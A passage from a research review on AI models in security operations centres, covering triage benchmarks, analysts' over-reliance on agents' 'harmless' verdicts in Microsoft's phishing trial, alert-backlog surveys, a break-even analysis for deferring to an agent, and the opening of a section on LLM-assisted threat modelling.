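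That objection applies less to the test's findings on tool use. Claude Fable 5 used its tools 309 times in the whole test, while DeepSeek v4 Flash used them 4,450 times and earned only 73.0% of the points. Analysts should not take a long list of searches as a sign that an investigation was thorough.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Direct prompting judged about 93% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH correctly but missed 40% of the attacks. On a smaller SIABench set of 35 alerts, GPT-5 was 97% accurate but missed one of the five attacks. Both accuracy figures overstate how well attacks were detected, because most of the alerts were not attacks.

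Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a model answers the same problem correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, grouped into families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96–98% correctly. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. The best result was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the security tests above included that model.

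The size of this gap does not apply to a SOC, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the errors involved reading images. But models do give inconsistent results in security work. Jajodia and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on the same investigations, and the results varied despite settings meant to remove randomness. The agents sometimes chose different commands for similar questions, and one wrong command could change the final answer.

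A model's single-try score does not justify expecting it to handle a phishing alert correctly on Tuesday because it handled a similar one correctly on Monday. Two models that are each right 97% of the time can need different checks. If one fails at random, running it again will often expose the error. If the other always fails on the same 3% of alerts, running it again only repeats the mistake, and an attacker who discovers the blind spot can keep using it.

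### Faulty reasoning and missing local knowledge

Some errors come from the model's own limitations and others from missing information. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether a skilled analyst from another firm would have reached the right answer from the same records.

AIDA's one miss in the second scenario was a reasoning error. The Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a much larger scan, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge both accepted that evidence, and AIDA closed the alert. A wider search would have found the rest of the scan in the SIEM. Incomplete repair plans are mostly reasoning errors too, because an outsider would know that a stolen password needs replacing. Better models and better procedures can reduce these errors.

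The nightly backups that one manager's model kept flagging as data theft are different, because even a skilled outsider would need the firm's maintenance schedule to recognise them as harmless. ALERT-BENCH has a few similarly ambiguous cases. Three of its attack alerts had log lines identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number, and these accounted for three of AIDA's seven misses.

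Even a stronger model won't know a firm's backup schedule unless someone gives it access. The AIDA paper suggests giving agents access to change records and information about approved maintenance, account roles and the purpose of each machine. Public benchmarks provide little evidence of how much this would help a particular firm, because most of their tasks include the information needed to solve them.

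A team may under-rely on a model if it mistakes missing local knowledge for faulty reasoning. After a month of false alarms about backups, analysts may ignore the model's warnings about data theft, even though linking it to the maintenance calendar would have prevented the false alarms. Local knowledge can also cause the model to miss an attack if it is too vague. A model told only that large transfers at night are backups may close the alert when an intruder copies the customer database one night. To distinguish the two, the model also needs details of which machine sends the backups, where they go and roughly how large they are.

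## Do analysts notice when the model is wrong?

Analysts often fail to notice when the model is wrong, especially when it misses an attack. In the best experiment so far, analysts who saw a model's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, while analysts without it missed 17%. Seeing the verdicts made no clear difference to how often they accepted a false alarm. Other studies mostly fit this pattern, but few tested professional analysts, and even fewer looked at attacks that a model had cleared.

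### Microsoft's phishing trial

Many organisations let employees report suspicious emails to the SOC. Most of these emails are harmless, but someone still has to check each one, and Microsoft sells an agent that sorts them. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested the agent's effect on 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft, where Bono works. Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not, one at a time, and could not go back. For each email, they could open a folder containing a screenshot, the source text, a list of links, screenshots of the linked pages, and safe copies of any attachments.

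Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- **Control (52 analysts)** saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Aware (56 analysts)** saw the emails that the agent had flagged first. The agent's verdict appeared on the page for each email, and a short explanation was in the folder. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
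- **Blind (59 analysts)** saw the emails in the same kind of order as the Aware group, but without verdicts, explanations or any mention of AI.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. To create a missed attack, Bono took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and attached the explanation the agent had written for a similar but harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a real one. To create a false accusation, Bono did the reverse with a harmless email.

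Each analyst's 25 emails consisted of four attacks that the agent had caught, 19 harmless emails that it had cleared, and two planted errors, one a missed attack and the other a false accusation. The accuracy figures given to the Aware group were therefore exactly right for these emails.

### The bias runs one way

The Control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its results show how analysts judged the same kinds of email unaided. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agent had no effect.

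| What the agent did | What the analyst did | Aware | Control | Difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged an attack | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% | 6 | 0.367 |
| Correctly cleared a harmless email | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% | 21 | 0.009 |
| Wrongly flagged a harmless email | Called it malicious (an error) | 54% | 48% | 6 | 0.568 |
| Wrongly cleared an attack | Called it harmless (an error) | 46% | 17% | 29 | 0.001 |

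Each analyst saw only one planted attack that the model missed, so the last row means that about 26 of the 56 Aware analysts failed to catch it, compared with about 9 of the 52 in the Control group.

Bono writes that analysts were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts. This is compatible with the last row, because it concerns only emails the agent had flagged. Analysts seem to have investigated those themselves, but they often accepted the agent's verdict when it called an email harmless. At one point Bono drops the word "malicious" and writes that analysts do not simply rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts, which is broader than the results support.

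The agent's "harmless" verdicts also did some good. Control analysts wrongly called 35% of the correctly cleared emails malicious, while Aware analysts did so for only 14%. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, offers a way to separate how well people tell attacks from harmless emails from how readily they call anything an attack. Its measure of the former is

*d′* = *z*(share of attacks called malicious) − *z*(share of harmless emails called malicious),

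where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the emails that the agent had cleared, rightly or wrongly, *d′* comes to about 1.3 in the Control group and 1.2 in the Aware group. So the Aware analysts could still tell the two apart nearly as well, but they apparently wanted more evidence before contradicting the agent. Whether that was a good trade depends on what a missed attack costs.

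Analysts did poorly on the planted harmless email with or without the agent, and about half called it malicious in each case. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the estimate of the agent's effect is imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 13 percentage points fewer errors to 24 points more, compared with 12 to 46 points more for missed attacks. The trial is good evidence that analysts over-relied on the agent's "harmless" verdicts, but it leaves open whether they also over-relied, to a lesser degree, on its "malicious" ones.

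### Limits of the trial

Bono planted the errors and made sure that the false explanations did not obviously conflict with the emails. A real agent may fail mostly on difficult emails that analysts would also get wrong, or its explanations may contain visible mistakes. It is hard to say whether analysts would catch more or fewer of a real agent's errors than of the planted ones.

The order of the emails may also have contributed. In the Aware group, the planted attack was always among the last 20 emails, all of which were marked harmless, whereas in the Control group it could appear anywhere. Some analysts may have missed it because they were tired or had just seen a long run of harmless emails. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so it could help to settle this, but Bono leaves it out of the comparison of errors.

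In the trial, analysts used an unfamiliar tool for a single session. Analysts who use an agent for months may check it less as they get used to it, or more if its mistakes have embarrassed them. Attacks also made up a fifth of each analyst's emails, which is more than in most real queues. When attacks are rarer, analysts have even less reason to doubt a "harmless" verdict.

Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, and that is a reason to want an independent repeat. Bono uses the finding about missed attacks to defend the product's default setting, under which the agent closes emails it judges harmless and no analyst sees them. Bono argues that analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway. But aware analysts caught 54% of the planted missed attacks, and they would have caught none under the default setting.

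### Why cleared items get less scrutiny

Automation bias is usually explained by limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military. They traced the bias to how people divide their attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. An aid that marks a few items as dangerous directs attention to those items and implies that people need not check the others.

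The timings in Bono's trial fit this account. Aware analysts spent 53% more time than Control analysts on malicious emails and 24% less on harmless ones, although the second difference could be due to chance. The two groups spent about the same total time.

The two kinds of verdict also differ in how easy they are to check. One of the agent's explanations for a malicious verdict was that the email was a fake DocuSign notice with a link to a suspicious domain, and an analyst can look at that link in seconds. An explanation for a harmless verdict was that the analysis had found no evidence of phishing, scams or malware, which an analyst can check only by repeating the search. Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. That would help explain the one-way bias, though Bono did not test it. In the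 clerk's case, an analyst could quickly confirm that a forwarding rule exists, but would have to search the whole mailbox to check a finding of "no sign of compromise".

Effort seems to matter in other kinds of work too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI more favourably. In a SOC, an analyst may be able to close an alert with one click but has to start an investigation to contradict a "harmless" verdict.

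### Fluent reasons and confident wording

Language models may add to the problem because they write well. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users can mistake polish for reliability, since a model presents invented content in the same fluent, often confident language it uses for facts.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people notice when a model is wrong. In the experiment, 125 high-school graduates each judged a model's answers to eight science and mathematics problems that were probably too hard for them. Half the answers were wrong. The results below cover three of the experiment's five versions, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

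| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | about 53% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 75% | about 58% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | about 47% |

People accepted both right and wrong answers more often when shown an argument in favour of the answer, but acceptance rose more for right answers. With only 25 people per version, the five-point rise for wrong answers could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing, which seems too strong for these figures. However, they cite an earlier study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations also increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

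Confident wording has a similar effect in security tasks. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people judged phishing emails and 24 judged records of network traffic. None was a professional analyst. They worked first alone and then with a model, except for some of the phishing group, who did the reverse. In the phishing task, the odds that participants followed the model's advice were almost five times as high when it gave a definite verdict as when it hedged. The models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, were already old in 2025, but a newer model's errors can sound just as definite.

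Analysts may also read prose too quickly. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 students triage simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. They judged 71% of alerts correctly when the model gave its reasons in two or three sentences, and 82% when they saw a confidence bar and could open the written reasons beneath it. Participants worked fastest with prose alone, and the novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that the sample is too small for general conclusions.

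It is less clear that experience protects analysts. The novices in Rajhans's study trusted prose too much, but in Bono's trial, analysts with under a year's experience caught 8–9 percentage points more attacks overall than more experienced analysts. Bono suggests this is because juniors have more recent practice with reported phishing emails. In August 2026, Thurner and colleagues still listed as future work a comparison of junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and without a model.

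### Experiments in which people judged first

In some experiments, under-reliance was the more common error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they switched to follow incorrect advice.

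Medical experts were also misled fairly rarely in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study in which they estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue before and after seeing an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI led them to correct an error. Time pressure did not change how often they were misled, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

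Participants in Tariq and colleagues' study showed a similar balance. They changed a wrong answer to match correct advice in 28 cases, kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 14, and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice in only 8. With the model's help, they also caught 75% of intrusions, up from 59%.

Differences in set-up may explain why these results seem to contradict Bono's. In the West Point and pathology studies, people formed their own view before they saw the AI's, whereas the Aware analysts saw the agent's verdict on the same page as the question. Someone who has already committed to an answer has a reason to defend it. The West Point study also tested only errors of commission, as the paper acknowledges, so it can't show whether people overlook what an aid fails to flag.

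The percentages are not directly comparable either, because the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, while Bono's 46% is a share of cases where the agent was wrong.

### Checking in a working SOC

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) provide rare evidence from live work in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. They built an agent for a university SOC staffed mainly by students. The agent investigated a ticket, gave a verdict and drafted the closing report. Six of the more experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets they chose over about three months.

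The agent judged 38 tickets harmless, and analysts closed all of them as harmless (calculated from the published counts). It judged 30 malicious, and analysts lowered the verdict on 8 of those, 7 of them to harmless. One of the seven was a clear error by the agent, which had read a malicious file's identifier in the alert's reference notes and reported the file as present on the machine. The researchers considered the other six judgement calls.

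So analysts challenged the model's verdict when it labelled an alert malicious but accepted it when the label was harmless, as in the phishing trial. This is weak evidence of over-reliance because nobody independently checked the verdicts. Most alerts are harmless, and all 38 "harmless" verdicts may have been right.

The analysts wanted to check the agent's evidence. In the first month, when the agent reported its findings as text, they used it on only three tickets, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. Use rose sharply after the researchers made the agent attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Screenshots let an analyst confirm what a lookup returned without repeating it, but they can't reveal a lookup the agent should have made and didn't, so they give less protection against errors of omission.

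Before filing their reports, analysts deleted the agent's statement that it was uncertain on 26 tickets. They often had good reason. For example, fifteen of the tickets the agent was uncertain about concerned a tunnelling service that students commonly run on their own devices, so analysts closed them as harmless. But a colleague who later reads a report without the statement will not know that the agent was uncertain.

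### When everyone asks the same model

A second analyst may miss an error if both analysts consulted the same model. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, ran two focus groups of master's students with a background in security. Eleven students worked unaided and ten could use any language model. The tasks covered topics from an entry-level professional exam.

The students with a model generally gave better and more uniform answers on the easier tasks. Their password rankings were closer to the correct order and varied less. In written answers about preventing phishing, 70% of them recommended training, compared with 27% of the unaided group. But some unaided students suggested useful specific measures that were not among the main themes of the other group's answers, such as fingerprint login or isolating the mail server from the internal network.

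In a hard task, students had to match four defences to four threats. Those with a model did better on some pairs, but they often assigned redundancy (spare systems and copies of data) to stealthy long-term intrusions and attacks on unknown software flaws. Redundancy does little against either, and is much more useful when an attacker floods a service with traffic or encrypts its data. Several students made the same plausible mistake, as would be expected if they had relied on similar advice.

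A study this small can suggest this risk but not measure it. Each student accounts for 9 or 10 percentage points of a group's result, and the groups also differed in age. The paper reports that psychologically resilient students benefited most from the model, with a correlation of 0.86. That figure comes from ten people whose resilience scores barely differed (a standard deviation of 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30), so a team should not use it to choose reviewers.

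### Analysts' confidence in their own checking

In vendor Swimlane's 2026 survey of 500 security staff in the United States and UK, 92% were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In Bono's trial, however, 54% of the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts caught a planted error in which the agent missed an attack.

The survey and the trial involved different people and tools, so the gap does not measure overconfidence exactly. Survey respondents may also have imagined examining a recommendation they already had reason to doubt, and many of them could probably find the error in that case. The Aware analysts had difficulty because nothing marked the one wrong clearance among 20.

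Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports on a 2026 SANS Institute survey of 536 IT and security professionals. Two-thirds said that AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than twenty times. These figures include only errors that someone discovered. When analysts miss a model's error, they may count it as another time the model was right, so their confidence in the model can grow even while attacks go undetected.

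Analysts may also be wary of the wrong kind of verdict. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, told Help Net Security that practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but far less comfortable letting it confirm that an alert is a real attack. In Bono's trial, however, the clearest over-reliance was on verdicts of "not malicious".

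## What does too little reliance cost, and when is deferring to the model right?

A security team that ignores a useful model leaves alerts unread, responds more slowly and repeats work the model has already done correctly. Whether the team should accept the model's verdicts depends mainly on how many attacks the model misses and how much harm each one does.

### Alerts that nobody investigates

ITPro reports that in Dropzone AI's 2026 survey, organisations never investigated 55% of their alerts, and only 2% said they fully investigated every one. Other surveys put the uninvestigated share between 28% and 63%. Kohgadai reports an average of 28% and a median of 22%. Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026), which surveyed 649 practitioners in North America, implies 63%. Techzine's *AI redt SOC-teams niet van ruis op de lijn* also reports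 63%, from Vectra AI's survey of 1,450 security professionals.

The companies behind all four surveys sell AI for security work, so they have a commercial interest in reporting a large backlog. The surveys probably also differ in what respondents count as investigating, since a glance at an alert's title might qualify in one SOC and not in another. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a SANS Institute paper, puts the share of alerts left unexamined at nearly half in many organisations. It seems safe to conclude that many teams leave a large share of their alerts unexamined, but not to rely on any one percentage.

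Most of those alerts are harmless. If 10 of every 100,000 alerts come from attacks, a team that skipped 55% of alerts at random would leave five or six of those 10 unexamined. Teams mostly skip alerts with low severity scores, so they should miss fewer than that, but still some. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026), using data from the vendor Intezer, estimates that about 54 real threats a year are among the low-severity alerts at an average organisation with 450,000 alerts. The article describes the 54 as 1% of those alerts, but 1% would be 4,500, so it is presumably 1% of confirmed incidents. In Kohgadai's survey, 60% of respondents said an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter, for example because it put customer data at risk.

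Under-reliance on models explains only part of this backlog. British firms in the Dropzone survey had the highest rate of AI use in their SOCs but investigated the smallest share of alerts. Candon of Dropzone attributes this to their reliance on chat assistants.

### How quickly intruders move

A correct verdict may also come too late. Kohgadai reports that, on average, an investigation is completed more than two hours after the alert fires. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminal groups' average "breakout time", the time between first access and the move to another machine, was 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds. In KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), which covers more than 750 major incidents, the fastest quarter of intruders began taking data out within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes a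 year earlier.

Intruders who use a stolen account, as in the clerk's case, may not need to break into a second machine. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting report (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. If the alert on the clerk's login fires at 3.14 on a Sunday morning and waits for the Monday shift, even a perfect investigation will come too late to protect the mailbox.

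Some attacks leave no useful time to respond. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes criminals who break into a network and then hand access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. The median time before the handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the people who break in now often install the other group's tools straight away. Kutscher advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as high priority. Overloaded teams are tempted to skip such alerts.

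Other intruders stay for a long time. In Mandiant's cases, the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, and it was 122 days for espionage. A two-hour delay matters little in such cases, as long as somebody investigates. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) explains that in many of the company's cases the evidence had been in the logs, but teams had to piece it together from disconnected systems during the attack. Models are fairly good at collecting and reading records, so refusing their help with this work could be harmful.

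### What analysts gained in trials

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, last updated in March 2024) reports early experiments on an assistant that Microsoft sells to security teams. People from outside the company summarised an incident, analysed a script, wrote an incident report and worked through a guided response. The assistant made both novices and security professionals much faster and more accurate. Microsoft ran the trials on its own product, and models have changed so much since that the result is mainly of historical interest.

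A more recent trial, Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), compared analysts working by hand with analysts using Dropzone AI's investigation tool. The 148 participants each investigated two simulated alerts, one about a publicly accessible store of files on Amazon's cloud and one about failed logins to a Microsoft account system. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives the results:

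| | By hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion, file-store alert | 68% | 97% |
| Correct conclusion, failed-login alert | 63% | 85% |
| Fall in completeness from one alert to the next | 29% | 16% |

Analysts with the tool were also 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other. The researchers measured completeness by checking each investigation against seven steps that experts considered necessary. The alliance, an industry body, attributes the fall to fatigue, but the later alert may have been harder.

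The alliance's announcements do not name a funder, but Dropzone AI's own press release presented the study as research the company was publishing. Dropzone clearly had an interest in the outcome. The high scores suggest that the tool was right about both alerts. If so, the study measured what analysts gain by relying on a model when it is right, and its 22–29 point improvement in accuracy gives little evidence of what happens when the model is wrong.

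In the phishing trial, Bono calculated that analysts who read only the emails flagged by Microsoft's agent would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as analysts without the agent. Under less favourable assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious emails, they would find 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from not reading the emails that the agent had cleared, and the other 17% came from its verdicts and explanations. Most of the gain therefore depends on deferring to "harmless" verdicts, which is also where over-reliance was clearest in the trial. A team that rechecks every cleared email avoids that risk but loses most of the gain.

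### Why analysts distrust the tools

Analysts have often had good reasons for doubt. In a survey by SANS (2025), 66% said AI tools raised too many false alarms and made more work. Techzine reports that 51% of the professionals in Vectra AI's survey thought security tools in general added to their workload, and 58% were frustrated by vendors' empty promises and by products that need constant adjustment. An analyst who has spent years closing false alarms from products advertised as intelligent has some reason to expect the same from a language model.

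Models that lack local information also disappoint analysts. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a vendor's AI tool for writing SIEM searches. The tool had no access to some of the company's important logs, so it mostly produced searches like the examples in the vendor's online documentation. The analysts did not need help with those, so ignoring the tool was appropriate in this case.

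Checking can also take longer than doing the work. Banstola and colleagues point out that this would defeat the purpose of automation. Suppose a ticket takes *m* minutes by hand, checking the model's draft takes *c* minutes, and a share *q* of drafts survive the check. If the analyst redoes the rest from the beginning, the average time per ticket is

*c* + (1 − *q*)*m*,

which is less than *m* only if *c* < *qm*. For a 15-minute ticket, an analyst who can use 90% of the drafts saves time as long as each check takes less than 13.5 minutes. If only half the drafts are usable, the limit falls to 7.5 minutes.

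The same inequality helps explain why people can swing between under-reliance and over-reliance. When checking a "harmless" verdict means repeating the search, *c* is about as large as *m*, so the model saves time only if the analyst accepts the verdict unchecked. Busier analysts may do that, while more cautious ones may stop using the model.

### Two assistants built inside working SOCs

Two field studies show what can persuade sceptical analysts to use a model. In both, doctoral students joined a SOC, did some of its work and built assistants with the analysts.

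Hahn and colleagues spent six months with the security staff of a multinational company, and 18 people took part in the study. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, a workshop paper by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues on the same fieldwork, reports that the team began with a demonstration tool and asked managers, lawyers and analysts what they needed. The team then built three tools: one wrote SIEM searches, one helped find the root cause of an incident, and one looked for machines that had stopped reporting to the security system.

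At first, the search tool filled its searches with generic or invented values, which disrupted the analysts' work. The researchers had given it examples from the vendor's website and only one of their own, and it had no convenient way to read the alert under investigation. They then added a separate window for logs and asked the analysts for examples from real investigations. Supplying these was extra work for busy analysts, who were slow to do it until the SOC's director told them to. After these changes, analysts used the tool more often and found it much less disruptive.

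The tools ran on the company's own servers, so analysts could use them on alerts they were not allowed to paste into ChatGPT. The company was also cautious with the machine-finding tool, which needed permission to query internal systems before it could work automatically. The AI governance team did not approve this during the study, so analysts continued to feed it data by hand. They may have benefited less from the model than they could have, but this was because of an access policy and had little to do with their trust in the model.

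Hahn and colleagues did not measure accuracy or time saved, so their evidence of benefit comes from what analysts reported. One new recruit regularly started investigations with the root-cause tool and said it saved a lot of time. Another analyst used the tools only when needed, which seems closer to appropriate reliance than daily use for its own sake.

In the university study by Banstola and colleagues, the agent handled 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four. Use began to rise after the researchers added screenshots of the evidence. Analysts could rewrite the agent's standing instructions to match their own investigation routines and report layouts. When they did, a median of 98% of a draft's text stayed in the final report, compared with 70% under the original instructions. This doesn't prove that personal instructions caused the difference, because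 the analysts who wrote them may already have been keener on the agent.

Analysts kept at least some of the model's draft on 91% of the 108 tickets, but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. On 34 tickets they removed the action it had recommended, usually while keeping most of the investigation. But they sometimes discarded too much. When they rejected a draft, they tended to write the report from scratch, even if parts of the draft were sound.

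The agent probably saved time, though the evidence is rough. One frequent user took a median of 9.9 minutes per ticket with it, compared with the 10–20 minutes that analyst estimated for working by hand. Another took 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimated 15. A third took 20.6 minutes, which was within that analyst's estimate for complex tickets but far above the 8 minutes estimated for routine ones. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved 30–50% of the time, based partly on interviews with the three analysts.

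Both research teams studied tools they had built, and two senior researchers, Daniel Lende and Xinming Ou, worked on both projects. The agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Still, local examples and visible evidence plausibly encouraged use, since they address specific complaints that analysts had made. Neither study can show how often the analysts were right to accept the tools' output.

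### When deferring pays

We can use Bono's phishing trial to estimate when deferring does more good than harm. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts had a false-alarm rate 21 percentage points lower on harmless emails it had cleared, but a miss rate 29 points higher on attacks it had cleared by mistake. "Deferring" here means giving the agent's verdicts as much weight as those analysts did, which was well short of accepting every one.

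Let *H* be the number of harmless emails that the agent correctly clears and *M* the number of attacks that it wrongly clears. Deferring prevents about 0.21*H* false alarms and causes about 0.29*M* extra missed attacks. If one missed attack costs as much as *K* false alarms, deferring pays when

0.29*M* × *K* < 0.21*H*, or *K* < 0.72 × *H*/*M*.

Bono says that Microsoft's internal measurements put the agent's recall and precision at about 80%. If 120 of 1,000 reported emails were malicious, close to the 11.88% in Bono's random sample of live reports, such an agent would catch 96 attacks and miss 24. It would also flag 24 harmless emails. Of the 880 emails it cleared, 856 would be harmless and 24 would be the missed attacks.

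Deferring to the model would then prevent about 180 false alarms and cause about 7 more missed attacks. This is better overall if a missed attack does less harm than about 26 false alarms.

Whether a missed attack does as much harm as 26 false alarms depends on the team. Suppose that each false alarm wastes ten minutes, so that 26 of them waste a little over four hours. A missed phishing email often does no harm, since the employee who reported it was already suspicious, but a colleague may have received the same message and clicked. If one missed email in 50 leads to an intrusion that takes 200 hours to clean up, missed emails take an average of four hours each, just under the break-even point. These figures are invented, but they show that the decision can be close. The same team might reasonably defer to the model on ordinary junk but not on emails to people who can approve payments.

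Deferring to the agent probably made sense for the analysts in the trial. Bono awarded them four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email, so a miss lost them as many points as four false alarms. The agent had cleared 19 harmless emails and one attack, and on these deferring gained an analyst about 4 points on average and lost about 1.2. To cancel out the gain, a miss would have had to lose as many points as about 14 false alarms. An analyst who missed the planted attack over-relied on the agent in that instance, but may still have been following a sensible policy for that pay scheme. A real SOC where missed attacks do far more harm relative to false alarms would need a different policy.

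### How a better agent changes the answer

The table repeats the calculation for 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, with precision fixed at 80%.

| Agent's recall | Attacks wrongly cleared | Harmless emails cleared | Deferring pays if one miss costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | 862 | 13 false alarms |
| 80% | 24 | 856 | 26 false alarms |
| 90% | 12 | 853 | 51 false alarms |
| 95% | 6 | about 852 | 103 false alarms |
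| 99% | about 1 | about 850 | about 510 false alarms |

Each time the agent's miss rate halves, the break-even roughly doubles. Higher precision barely changes the break-even, because it mainly affects the emails the agent flags. An agent with 80% recall and 95% precision would still have a break-even of about 26.

The base rate matters as much as recall. If only 12 of the 1,000 emails were malicious, the break-even for the 80% agent would rise to almost 300 false alarms. If a phishing campaign raised the number of malicious emails to 300, the break-even would fall to about 8. Analysts should therefore defer less during a campaign, even though that is when they have the most emails to read and are most tempted to defer more.

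The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The 21 and 29 points come from one trial with planted errors. Treating the two estimates as independent, a rough 95% interval for the break-even of 26 runs from about 10 to 70.
- Analysts might defer more to a better agent. If they accepted every "harmless" verdict, the multiplier would be 0.42 instead of 0.72, since they would avoid all the false alarms that unaided analysts raised (35%) but miss the 83% of wrongly cleared attacks that unaided analysts caught. The break-even would then be about 15 for the 80% agent and 300 for the 99% agent.
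- The formula treats all missed attacks as equally costly. If capable attackers learn which emails the agent clears, its misses may be fewer than before but much more harmful.
- It leaves out analysts' reading time, which was about the same in both groups in the trial.

A team also needs to know its agent's recall fairly accurately. The agent in Bono's trial caught all 11 malicious emails in the original set, but an agent with 80% recall would also catch all 11 about 9% of the time. Eleven successes are too few to tell whether the team should use the 80% or the 99% row of the table.

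The comparison is easier for alerts that nobody would otherwise investigate. Any attacks among them are already being missed, so accepting a model's "harmless" verdict cannot add missed attacks, and every attack the model catches is a gain. Suppose an organisation has 450,000 alerts a year and ignores 55% of them. The AIDA system cost 11 cents per alert in testing, and at that rate a model could investigate all the ignored alerts for about $27,000 a year. If the model also matched AIDA's error rate on harmless alerts, analysts would receive roughly 3,000 extra false alarms a year, or eight a day. That is probably worthwhile, unless the extra alerts keep analysts from more important work.

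Having a model read those alerts still carries some risk. An analyst investigating a later incident may go back to an alert that clearly hasn't been examined, but may pass over one that a model has marked "investigated, harmless".

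## Can a model do a team's threat modelling?

A language model can draft a list of threats to a new system in minutes, and some of those threats will be worth acting on. It is much less clear whether the model can replace the team's own work. The published tests are few and mostly use old or small models, and a team cannot easily tell what a generated list leaves out. Practitioners also disagree about whether the list is the main point of threat modelling.

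### From a description to a list

STRIDE GPT is an open-source tool by Matthew Adams, head of security enablement at the bank Citi. In an interview with SE Radio, a software engineering podcast, Adams explained how it works:

1. The user describes the system in writing, uploads an architecture diagram, or gives the address of a code repository. In the last two cases, a model first turns the material into a description.
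2. The user adds basic facts, such as the type of application.
3. The tool puts all of this into a prompt and sends it to a model, which typically returns two or three threats for each of the six STRIDE categories.
4. If the user wants more, further prompts produce mitigations, risk scores, attack trees (diagrams of the routes an attacker could take) and test cases for checking that the mitigations work.

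The tool relies mainly on the model's general knowledge of security. Adams said the tool has no information about how much risk a firm accepts or what the firm's policies require unless someone supplies it. The tool can also misinterpret company jargon such as "vault service", which could mean either of two vendors' password stores or a physical vault.

### The expenses system again

Suppose the manufacturing firm uses such a tool to model threats to its expenses system. An engineer describes the steps from receipt to Friday payment and says that employees log in through the firm's single sign-on. The three threats below are invented.

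| | Threat | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | On Thursday night, an intruder changes the bank account number on an approved claim, and the server pays it on Friday | Lock the account number at approval and check it again before payment |
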